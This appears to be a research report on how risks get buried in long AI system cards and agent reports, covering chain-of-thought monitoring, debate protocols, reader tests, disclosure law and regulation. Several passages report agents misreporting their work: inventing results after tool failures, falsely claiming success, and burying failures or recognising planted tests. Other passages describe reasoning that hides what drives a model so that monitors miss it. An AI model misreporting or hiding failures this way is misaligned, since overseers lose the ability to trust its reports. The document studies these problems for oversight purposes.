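The chance was close to 90 per cent for one model given a hint about a professor's opinion, but it stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. For two other kinds of hint, the extra attempts made little difference. So incompleteness may explain some omissions, but not all.

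The figure of 90 per cent is possible even if most explanations omit the hint. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89 per cent. Only about two of the 16 explanations would mention the hint, so a person who read just one would probably miss it. The experiment also tested the effect of more attempts rather than a longer chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava avoided lengthening the chain because models may stop early, and forcing them to continue could produce unnatural text.

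### Do the measures work?

Measures of faithfulness can disagree by more than any plausible effect of length. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same responses with different methods. A keyword search followed by a panel of three AI judges gave Qwen3.5-27B a faithfulness rate of 98.9 per cent, the highest of the 12 models. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3 per cent and it ranked seventh.

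Length can also affect the scoring. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, and only when the keyword search had found nothing. Assuming four characters per token, that is about a quarter of a typical chain from OLMo-3-7B-Think. If the model paraphrased the hint somewhere in the rest, the panel would not have seen it.

Methods that don't use hints can fail too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several faithfulness measures on two models, one already known to be more faithful than the other. One measure, based on how much a model's predictions change when its reasoning is removed, ranked them in the wrong order.

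The hint test is also becoming less useful because recent models often ignore the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose measuring whether a model's explanation helps other AI models predict what that model will do in a related case. If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time when they see only the model's answer, and 80 per cent when they also see its explanation, the explanation removes a third of their errors.

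Across 18 models, explanations removed up to a third of prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about how the model decides. This kind of test is well suited to studying length, because padding should not improve the result unless it helps with prediction.

Reading a chain of thought more carefully may sometimes not help. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drives the model's behaviour. Leading AI monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance. The researchers chose these tasks because they are difficult, so the results don't show how often monitoring fails in ordinary use.

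### A flaw that nobody can find

A hint is easy to recognise once someone points it out, but a long argument can contain a false step that even an expert can't find. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after finding it in experiments on debate.

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for a human judge to settle. The judge reads only a fraction of the argument, so the method relies on the second debater knowing where the flaw is.

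Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor between 2 and 92. The debater divides that range into seven groups of 13 numbers (2 to 14, 15 to 27, and so on up to 80 to 92) and claims of each group that it contains no factor. The first six claims are true, but the last is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

An opponent can easily find the factor of such a small number. If the number has hundreds of digits, a quick test can still show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Both debaters then know that one of the seven claims is false, but neither knows which. If the dishonest debater splits each challenged claim into seven more, an opponent who guesses has a one in 343 chance of following the flaw through three rounds. Otherwise the judge checks a true claim, and the dishonest debater seems right.

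This isn't quite obfuscation by volume, because a reader may reach the hidden false claim without recognising that it is false. Putting it on the first page wouldn't help. A judge also can't simply reject any long argument that an opponent insists has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, judges how likely each part is to be true:

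1. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover chooses a smaller claim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. The prover gains by correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors and loses by getting it wrong.

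In the prime number example, the estimator can assign probability 0 to the number being prime and 6/7 to each of the seven claims being true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one claim is false. If the prover picks a true claim, the estimate is off by only 1/7, so the prover gains little. After another split into seven, the error is at most 1/49.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average gains in this way without needing far more computing power than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can win under two assumptions. The first is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim in its argument. The second is stability, meaning that small errors about the parts can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε probability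 of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Now suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them essential. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors never coincide, there is always one wrong step and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. The protocol can't reliably tell such an argument from an obfuscated one, so it may reject the argument even when it is correct.

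The prover can't avoid the difficulty by dividing the argument differently. The proof's limit on the estimator's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is about two million for seven claims and a billion for ten, so each split has to be small. But smaller splits mean more rounds, and the honest prover's guaranteed average reward shrinks with each round. With ρ at 4 and three levels of splitting, that reward is 1/4^4, or 1/256.

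These are mathematical results, not tests of how AI models behave in a debate. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. An earlier protocol by some of the same researchers avoided obfuscated arguments by making debaters write out the whole argument, but that gives up debate's main advantage, which is that the two sides can focus on a small part of the argument.

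## How can evaluators detect buried risk?

Once an evaluator has a list of the facts that matter to readers, there are four ways to test whether a document buries them:

| Method | What it measures | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reader test | What readers learn from a document in a limited time | Regulators require similar tests of medicine labels, and using one on system cards is a proposal |
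| Placement audit | Whether bad news is harder to find than equally important good news | A proposal that borrows its coding method from studies of model reports |
| Version comparison | What has moved, shrunk or disappeared | Researchers have compared company filings with software, and METR has read private versions of risk reports, but a fact-by-fact comparison is a proposal |
| Seeded-defect test | Whether an agent's report tells readers about a known failure | Researchers have tested agents with planted failures, and adding readers with a time limit is a proposal |

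### A timed reader test

The test would work like this:

1. Experts list the facts that matter to one kind of reader, such as an official deciding whether to rely on a monitor. They turn the list into true and false statements before the test begins.
2. The evaluator divides readers at random into three groups. One gets the full document for 30 minutes, one gets the full document with no time limit, and one gets a short version for 30 minutes.
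3. The readers hand back the document and estimate the probability that each statement is true.
4. The evaluator compares the errors of the three groups.

If readers do much better without a time limit, the document contains the facts but takes too long to read. Errors that persist without the limit suggest that the document omits facts or explains them unclearly. Difficult language also slows people down, which is why the test needs the third group, who read the short version. If that version keeps the original wording of the important passages, any advantage it gives must come from the removed text or the new order.

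It also helps to have a fourth group that reads nothing, since some people will already know the answers from the news.

Medicine regulators have long experience with a similar test. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* explains how companies should test the leaflets that come with medicines. An interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions, and the participant finds each answer in the leaflet and explains it in their own words. The interviewer records separately whether the participant found the answer and whether they understood it. An answer that takes more than two minutes to find often counts as not found.

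Readers often have more trouble finding information than understanding it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of three medicine leaflets that complied with EU rules. Readers found only 75 per cent of the topics but understood about 90 per cent of what they found, so they missed 25 per cent of the topics because they couldn't find them and only about 7.5 per cent because they didn't understand them.

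Researchers have also tested a document that resembles a risk report, a summary of how the European Medicines Agency decided to approve a medicine. In *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor, 2013), 40 members of the public read the summary in four rounds of ten.

In leaflet tests, people hear the question first and then look for the answer. But someone opening a system card may not know there is a monitoring problem to look for. This is why readers in the proposed test hand the document back before they see the statements. The test then partly measures memory, so readers should be allowed to take notes.

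### A worked example

The Brier score measures how far a person's probabilities are from the truth. For each statement, it is

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The reader's score is the average over all the statements, so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Giving a 90 per cent probability to a false statement scores 0.81, so the measure separates readers who are misled from readers who just don't know. It also rewards sincerity. Someone who thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely to be true can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

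Suppose an AI company publishes a 300-page system card, and one reader from each group judges five statements:

| Statement | True? | Full card, 30 minutes | Full card, no limit | Short version, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside tester found the model harder to monitor than the last one | Yes | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| A safety filter was off during part of the testing | Yes | 50% | 90% | 80% |
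| The model passed the company's threshold for automated research | No | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| A training error affected more than 5 per cent of episodes | Yes | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| The model refuses fewer harmful requests than the last one | No | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.278** | **0.064** | **0.070** |

The reader with 30 minutes and the full card did slightly worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. Removing the time limit improved the score by 0.214. The short version helped almost as much, even with the 30-minute limit, so the poor result came mostly from the volume of text, not from difficult language.

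Most of the remaining error comes from the statement about training. The card gives the share of training episodes affected only as "a small fraction", so readers can't work out the percentage. The evaluator knows the true figure from private material. The test could not have detected this omission if the experts had taken all their facts from the published card.

### How many readers?

Comparing one reader per group is unreliable because people differ in skill and background. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, an evaluator needs about 35 readers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between the group averages, and about 141 in each group for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

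The group without a time limit would be expensive because reading the whole Mythos 5 card takes about 7 hours 45 minutes. That adds up to 271 hours for 35 people and almost 1,100 hours for 141. Testing only one chapter would save money but miss problems caused by the length of the whole card.

Small tests are useful for improving a draft. If 30 per cent of readers would miss a fact, a group of ten has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one person who misses it. Small tests are much less useful for certifying a finished document. In Norway, a question passes if 16 of 20 people find and understand the answer, but with that result the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent.

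US guidance is stricter about this uncertainty. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends that companies choose the most important messages and set a target for each before the study. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above its target.

The agency applied this rule to its own draft label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* tested 710 people. The target for the share of readers who understood each message was 90 per cent for the instruction to call 911 immediately, 85 per cent for the other steps and 80 per cent for two background messages. The 911 instruction failed because, although 90.3 per cent of readers understood it, the lower end of the confidence interval was 87.9 per cent. With this many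 readers, about 92.5 per cent would have had to understand it for it to pass. The label met six of the eight main objectives, and the agency accepted it while recommending that companies try to improve the 911 instruction.

An AI evaluator should also report readers' understanding of each important fact separately. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe a test of a contraceptive label with 11 main messages. At least 95 per cent of readers understood each of ten messages, but only 89 per cent understood the other, a warning for people who had had a blood clot. An average over all 11 would have hidden the most worrying result.

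Asking readers whether a card was clear would not be an adequate substitute for testing whether they understood it. In one US survey, 87 per cent of people who had received a medication guide rated it from about average to very easy to understand. When other researchers tested patients on such guides, the average score was 53 per cent.

Understanding a document better doesn't guarantee better decisions. In an experiment with 1,397 adults, people understood one-page guides better than a four-page guide but did no better at applying the information. Evaluators who test a system card on readers could therefore end by having them make a decision, such as whether to let the model run unsupervised overnight.

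### Auditing where findings appear

A placement audit needs no readers, so it is cheaper. It asks whether a company puts unfavourable findings in less prominent places than favourable findings of the same importance:

1. One person copies each finding onto a separate sheet without its page number or heading.
2. Experts rate the importance of each finding and mark it as favourable or unfavourable.
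3. Two other people independently record where each finding first appears, whether the summary mentions it, and how many words it gets.
4. The evaluator pairs favourable and unfavourable findings of equal importance and compares their positions.

Suppose a card has 12 pairs of findings, each with one favourable and one unfavourable, and the unfavourable finding comes later in ten of them. If the order were random, the unfavourable finding would come later in ten or more pairs about 2 per cent of the time. But findings in one card aren't really independent, because a single editorial choice can move a whole chapter. The same pattern across a dozen cards would be much stronger evidence.

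A document's length suggests an intent to bury risks only when bad news is harder to find than good news. When both are equally hard to find, the document may still leave readers uninformed.

Page numbers can also mislead. Anthropic put the capability benchmarks in the Mythos 5 card after all the safety chapters, so an evaluator who compared only page numbers might conclude that the company was burying its good news. A fairer method is to compare similar findings, such as two results from outside testers, and give more weight to whether each one reached the summary. Evaluators should also record separately whether each finding is good or bad for safety and for sales, because it can be good for one and bad for the other.

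Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, offer a good model for the coding. For most of the tests they examined, two analysts made their judgements separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed disagreements, settling a few by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the scores.

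### What reporting standards check

Reed and colleagues applied a standard called STREAM to reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For example, companies should say how many questions a test had, how human experts scored on it, and whether there were notable disagreements about the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

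STREAM partly guards against scattering information across documents, because information counts only if it is in the same document. But evaluators give the same credit for a detail on page 3 as for one on page 300, so a card could earn the point for reporting a disagreement even if no reader besides the evaluator found it.

One of Reed and colleagues' examples shows that disclosing a fact isn't enough if readers aren't told why it matters. In its o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, and disclosed that the models chose one answer from a list. When the test's developer later used a harder format, in which models had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The card didn't explain that the single-answer format might hide an improvement. The developer published its recommended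 format after the card came out, so the omission isn't evidence of concealment.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, comes closer to measuring whether readers can use what they are given. It scores the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain the method, which has 242 separate checks weighted by importance. Each check contributes to one of two scores:

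- **Transparency** covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- **Usefulness** covers whether people can get hold of the document, find their way around it and understand it.

A document that discloses everything but buries it should score well on transparency and badly on usefulness. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, shows a mild gap, scoring 88 per cent for transparency and 71 per cent for usefulness. It lost some points because its developers referred readers to other documents for details of public data sources.

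A summary can also score low on usefulness simply because it lacks detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56 per cent for transparency and 49 per cent for usefulness, mostly because Anthropic described its data only in general terms. Many other developers' summaries seem to have the same problem. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and criticised the summaries for insufficient detail.

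The scoring can both penalise and reward added length. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus lost a few points for irrelevant information, a rare example of a penalty for padding. But Blankvoort and colleagues also count optional sections as mandatory, to reward developers who provide more. The researchers judged usefulness themselves, so a reader test would be a good way to check that score.

### What changed since the last version?

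In a third method, the evaluator lists the important facts in the previous edition and looks for each of them in the new one. The evaluator marks each as unchanged, moved, shortened, made vaguer or missing, then checks whether the company announced any change.

For example, a fact-by-fact comparison would show that Anthropic gave a percentage for the accidental training on Mythos Preview's reasoning but not for the similar error with Mythos 5. The evaluator could then ask Anthropic for the missing percentage.

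A company may move or drop a fact for good reasons. It may have fixed the problem or replaced the test with a harder one, and a long-standing risk may deserve less space than a new one. As in the placement audit, the evaluator should check whether the company drops favourable facts as often as unfavourable ones.

Evaluators can learn more by comparing the public document with private material, as METR has done with Anthropic's risk reports. Earlier drafts would be even more revealing. If a warning was in the summary of one draft and on page 200 of the next, evaluators could ask who moved it and why. Few companies are likely to share their drafts voluntarily.

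STREAM has a partial solution for information that is too sensitive to publish. A company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the information. That body could also state whether the private version contains anything more important than the risks in the public summary.

### Planting failures for agents to report

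For an AI agent's work report, the evaluator can create the bad news. A seeded-defect test gives an agent a task that contains a known failure, such as a missing file or a crashed program, and measures whether a reader learns about it:

1. Record the failure before the test, and check that the agent could detect it.
2. Let the agent do the task and write its final report.
3. Check the agent trace to see whether the agent came across the failure.
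4. Give the report to someone who doesn't know about the failure. After two minutes, ask what went wrong, if anything.
5. Let the person finish reading, and ask again.

Smyth and colleagues have already done most of this. They planted one to four defects in each of their file-review tasks. They confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it no longer reported the defect after they removed it. But an AI judge with no time limit decided whether the final report identified each defect.

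The two-minute limit is meant to reflect how people check an agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking instead of full reviews. At 240 words a minute, a reader gets through 480 words in two minutes, or just over half of a 900-word report.

Suppose two agents each write 100 reports on tasks that failed:

| Number of reports | Agent A | Agent B |
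|---|---|---|
| Failure mentioned | 60 | 50 |
| Reader learns of it in two minutes | 35 | 48 |
| Reader learns of it only with more time | 20 | 1 |
| Reader finishes without noticing it | 5 | 1 |

A test that counts any mention of a failure would rank A above B, but a busy user would be better off with B because a third of the failures A disclosed were buried.

The third step is to determine whether the agent buried a risk or didn't know about it. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully report a mistaken judgement. An agent that never noticed a crash has a different problem from one that noticed it but didn't mention it until the last paragraph.

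In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents reported a tool failure honestly when they were told about it, but often made up a result or a reason for not giving one when they had to work out the failure for themselves. Depending on the prompt, agents behaved dishonestly in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. Evaluators should therefore test both announced and unannounced failures, and report the results separately.

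Whether a model admits a failure also depends on the user's request. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models the record of a failed tool and had them reply to the user. People scored all 3,600 responses. With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success 22.8 per cent of the time. Among the three models tested first, the rate was 85 per cent when the user insisted on one of a set of fixed answers, but close to zero when the request was neutral. The tasks also differed between these conditions, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

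Zhu and colleagues found that false claims of success fell to 9.3 per cent when the instructions asked for openness about failures, and to 0.8 per cent when the response also had to have four labelled sections: status, evidence, limitation and next action. This fixed format puts any failure where a reader will look for it, but it isn't clear from the experiment which part of the instructions caused the drop.

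Every task in that experiment had failed, so a model that always reported a problem would have done well. A seeded-defect test needs some tasks without a defect, to catch agents that raise false alarms and to keep readers from assuming something must be wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a new display can raise confidence more than accuracy, so the evaluator should also ask how confident readers are. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it, so mentioning a defect in the report doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it.

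This method could also test whether length hides errors, which is a gap in the existing evidence. An evaluator could add harmless text to a report without changing the sentence about the failure. If fewer readers then noticed the failure within two minutes, the extra text would be the likely cause.

### Who chooses the facts?

All four methods require someone to decide what is material. A company that chose its own list of material items could leave out whatever it wanted readers to miss.

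Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, derived 217 disclosure items from the documentation of 240 popular projects and gave more weight to items that appeared more often. This is a practical way to decide what developers can reasonably be expected to provide, but it would work badly for detecting buried risk, because a fact that companies rarely disclose would get a low weight however dangerous it was.

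Medicine regulators rank messages by what could happen if readers misunderstood them. An AI evaluator could do the same by tying each fact to a decision. For example, a warning about monitoring is material to an official if it would change whether they relied on the monitor.

Experts will disagree about some facts. STREAM's developers consulted 23 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, so one group's concerns are less likely to dominate. An evaluator could also calculate the results separately for each expert's list. If a card looks bad under only one expert's list, the finding is weak.

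### Can AI models replace human readers?

AI models can already score documents cheaply. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) spent less than $3 in total to have three models vote on whether the developers of 50 AI models had covered each subject in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

But the system searched the web for each subject and collected passages from many documents. It measured whether the information existed somewhere, which is a poor measure of what a person would learn from a system card in half an hour. Scattering a disclosure over five web pages might not have lowered the score.

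An AI model given the whole system card would be a poor substitute for a person with 30 minutes, because the model can read everything. Evaluators could record which pages a small group of people open in that time and give the model only those pages. They could then check whether people and models make similar errors on a few documents before relying on models for the rest. A model may also have seen news about the card during training, so it should first answer the questions without the document.

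When people read system cards through an AI assistant, evaluators should test the person and the assistant together. The person should write their own requests, since a prompt written by the evaluator might reveal what to look for.

### How companies could game the tests

If a company knew the statements in advance, it could move those facts to the first page and leave everything else where it was. No short list covers all the important risks, so others could stay buried. To make this harder, the evaluator could prepare 40 statements and choose 15 at random after publication. A company that moved only five of the 40 facts to the front would then gain an advantage on about two of the 15 statements.

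Placement audits are easier to game. A company can mention a serious finding in its summary but word it too blandly for anyone to notice, as in the remark about "somewhat denser" reasoning in the Mythos 5 card. A reader test would catch this. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes short, standard summaries of test results that are "hard to miss". Even these would need testing with readers. Yang, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people liked a new headline section in a medicine leaflet, but it didn't help them find or understand the information.

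Agents could learn to pass a seeded-defect test in a similar way. If training rewarded any entry under "limitation", a model could fill the space with trivial caveats and put the real failure last. A model might also recognise the planted failures as a test, report them clearly, and keep burying real ones. Evaluators could reduce this risk by including failures from ordinary work that users later discovered.

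## Which penalties reduce burying without causing silence?

A penalty for burying a risk is least likely to cause silence when the company has to disclose the risk anyway. If disclosure is optional, a company that can no longer put a risk deep in a long document may not publish it at all. Penalising only omission encourages companies to protect themselves by publishing everything. US securities law has dealt with both problems for decades, while the new AI disclosure laws have few rules about where in a document a risk must appear.

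### How courts treat buried facts

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a shareholder complained that a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, had left out important facts about a takeover. A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this test was too broad because managers afraid of being sued could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". They required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important.

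If a company's lawyers see a 1 per cent chance that leaving out a minor fact will cost $10 million in court, the expected cost of omitting it is $100,000. Adding a sentence costs almost nothing, so the lawyers add one. Thousands of such decisions produce a very long document unless somebody also penalises unnecessary text.

Under the "buried facts" doctrine, a court can find a disclosure inadequate even though the fact is in the document, which provides part of the missing penalty for burying facts. The doctrine covers facts buried in a voluminous document or revealed piecemeal, according to Inquirer Business' *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015). The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *Mcmahan & Co. v. Wherehouse Ent., Inc* (1990), judging disclosure by its ability to inform buyers accurately rather than by its literal truth.

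Courts rarely use the doctrine. *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) compares two Delaware decisions made two weeks apart. In one, shareholders had to calculate a financial adviser's fee themselves. A table listed total financing fees of $14.025 million, and a different filing disclosed, about 100 pages in, that the adviser's affiliate was providing 40 per cent of the loan. Applying that percentage to the total gives $5.6 million. The court blocked the vote, reasoning that investors would expect to find an adviser's conflicts of interest in one place and in plain English.

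In the other case, an adviser's shareholding appeared only in a separate 319-page filing, and the court accepted that. Greco points out that the adviser had a larger stake in its own client than in the other company, so there was no material conflict to disclose. The importance of a fact seems to matter more than the page it appears on. Greco describes an older case in which the summary and body of a prospectus explained a company's voting rules, but a footnote on the second-to-last page revealed that the rules were invalid. The court found the prospectus misleading.

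Judge Wald set out the federal test for buried facts in *Irving Kas, et al., Appellants v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc., et al* (1986). There must be some conceivable danger that a reasonable shareholder would fail to see how the scattered facts connect and what they mean together. The claim failed because the main text had already made two directors' close ties to the buyer obvious, even though some of their roles with it appeared only in annexes.

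Courts may also expect expert readers to find disclosures that are easy to miss. *no equitable relief for missed notice of meeting* (2006) describes a Delaware case in which the court disapproved of an inconspicuous notice in a press release but held that a diligent reader, especially a hedge fund analyst, would have seen it.

AISI's conclusion on page 215 of the Mythos 5 card might not count as buried under these tests, because the executive summary understates the problem but doesn't contradict AISI, and the table of contents lists the finding. These cases also protected shareholders, so a customer or official who relies on a system card would need another legal basis for a claim.

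### Did plain English help?

The SEC tried to prevent unclear disclosure instead of leaving it to the courts. Its *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) required companies selling securities to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in short sentences, everyday language and the active voice. They also had to avoid jargon and multiple negatives, and use tables or bullet points for complex material where possible. For the whole prospectus, the SEC warned against repetition that lengthens the document without improving the information.

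The SEC's rule limited the front cover to one page. After hearing from commenters, the SEC decided not to limit the length of the summary or the number of risk factors, or to make companies rank their risks. The rule therefore did more to address difficult language than to keep companies from burying important information in long disclosures.

The penalty for not complying was delay. The law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett told clients that SEC staff would consider compliance when a company asked them to speed up its registration. The threat of delay gives a company in a hurry to raise money a good reason to comply, but it has no effect once the sale is over.

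Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, examined filings from 1994 to 2009 and found that the rule had a substantive effect on how companies wrote. Companies were more likely to improve the style of their 10-Ks before issuing shares, although the rule didn't cover 10-Ks at first.

*Regulating Substance Through Form* (McClane, 2018) examined 2,255 prospectuses for companies going public and found that the use of plain English rose after the SEC's plain-English rule but later declined. Some of the SEC's other attempts to regulate style had no effect or made the targeted section worse. The average prospectus also grew from just under 43,000 words in 2000 to over 115,000 in 2015, which increased the reading time from three hours to eight.

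The benefits to investors are less certain. McClane linked poor compliance to larger first-day jumps in share prices, which often indicate that investors were unsure what a company was worth. However, the link between better overall plain-English scores and smaller jumps was not statistically significant. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?* (2016) describes a study that found a substantial link between readability and borrowing costs. To test whether readability was the cause, the researchers compared companies that had to write a new prospectus under the rule with companies that had already registered.

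The SEC later devoted only 51 words of a 341-page consultation on improving disclosure to plain English, according to IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016).

### Do short summaries change decisions?

A mandatory summary deals with length more directly. Since 2009, US mutual funds have been able to give investors a summary prospectus of a few pages and provide the full version on request. John Beshears and colleagues tested the format by asking Harvard staff to choose investments using either the summaries or the full documents. People with summaries decided faster and chose portfolios that were about as good. Both groups did little to avoid high sales charges.

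In 2016, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton reported that simplified wording and warning labels in privacy notices had hardly any effect on what people understood or agreed to share.

These experiments suggest that a short summary won't change many decisions by itself, though the time it saves is still useful to someone with a 319-page card. An official deciding whether to rely on a monitor also probably has more reason to pay attention than someone installing an app.

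### What must AI developers publish?

The main AI disclosure laws cover only the largest models. The thresholds are 10^25 training operations for the EU's AI Act and 10^26 for California's law, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Model cards are voluntary for smaller models. Chae and colleagues found that safety information for the 500 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face was often buried in general documentation files.

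California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", which seems to apply to the report as a whole and not to each finding. The law does not require the report to be short, and it lets developers put the required information in a larger document such as a system card, so a 319-page card can satisfy it.

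Burying a risk could still breach the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The case for a violation would be strongest where a fact deep in the card contradicts a reassuring summary, as with the invalid voting rules. It would be harder to challenge a summary that only omits a finding, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

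New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers have amended it to follow California's law closely, so the same argument about misleading statements should apply. Neither law limits the length of disclosures. The maximum penalty under the RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

**The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed model report, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The main requirement is that the report be complete. Developers publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers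 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Burying a risk in a model report would probably not breach the code if the report was complete, since specialists at the AI Office are supposed to read all of it. The public might never learn of the risk if the published summary left it out. The code requires only a high-level description of the results in that summary, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

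### Precision or silence?

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment that shows what can happen when a rule makes disclosure clearer but leaves it optional. In fixed roles, 158 people played 15 rounds of a game. A sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and earned more if the receiver guessed high, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. Senders couldn't lie, but they could stay silent.

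One group of senders could use vague messages, so a sender with a 2 could truthfully report "between 2 and 5". The other group had to report the exact number or nothing. Senders disclosed something in 75 per cent of rounds when they could be vague, but in 51.5 per cent when they had to be precise.

Whether precision helps receivers depends on how they interpret silence and vagueness. In the model behind the experiment, naive receivers guess the middle of whatever range is possible, so they guess 3.5 for "between 2 and 5" and 2.5 for silence. Sophisticated receivers realise that the sender is probably hiding a low number. The researchers classed 43 per cent of the receivers as naive. With that share, the model predicts that senders with a 0 or 1 will stay silent under the precise rule, which gives these average errors:

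| Receivers | Vague messages allowed | Exact number or silence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0.17 |
| All, with 43% naive | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Precision causes more silence and still informs receivers better on average, because naive receivers gain more than sophisticated ones lose.

The real results were weaker. Naive receivers' errors were 0.25 smaller under the precise rule, which was statistically significant. Across all receivers, the reduction was only 0.06 and could easily have been chance. It rose to 0.16 and became significant when the researchers counted only rounds in which senders had followed the model's best strategy. They chose this restriction after seeing the data because a few senders had stayed silent with a 5, a costly mistake they thought a company's lawyers would be unlikely to make.

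Under the precise rule, senders with a 2 also became less likely to stay silent as receivers grew more suspicious of silence. They disclosed the number 21 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 67 per cent in the last five. Readers of AI system cards may learn more slowly, because nobody tells them after each one what the company was hiding.

Deversi and colleagues conclude that regulators who can mandate disclosure should also require precise language. Their experiment tested vagueness rather than volume, so it is only indirect evidence about long documents.

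### Page limits, layers and length scores

Since June 2026, the EU has limited share prospectuses to 300 pages, not counting the summary or material that the company includes by referring to another document. If the same rule had applied to system cards, Anthropic could have met it by moving the 56 pages of capability benchmarks in the Mythos 5 card to a separate file, and AISI's conclusion would still have been on page 215.

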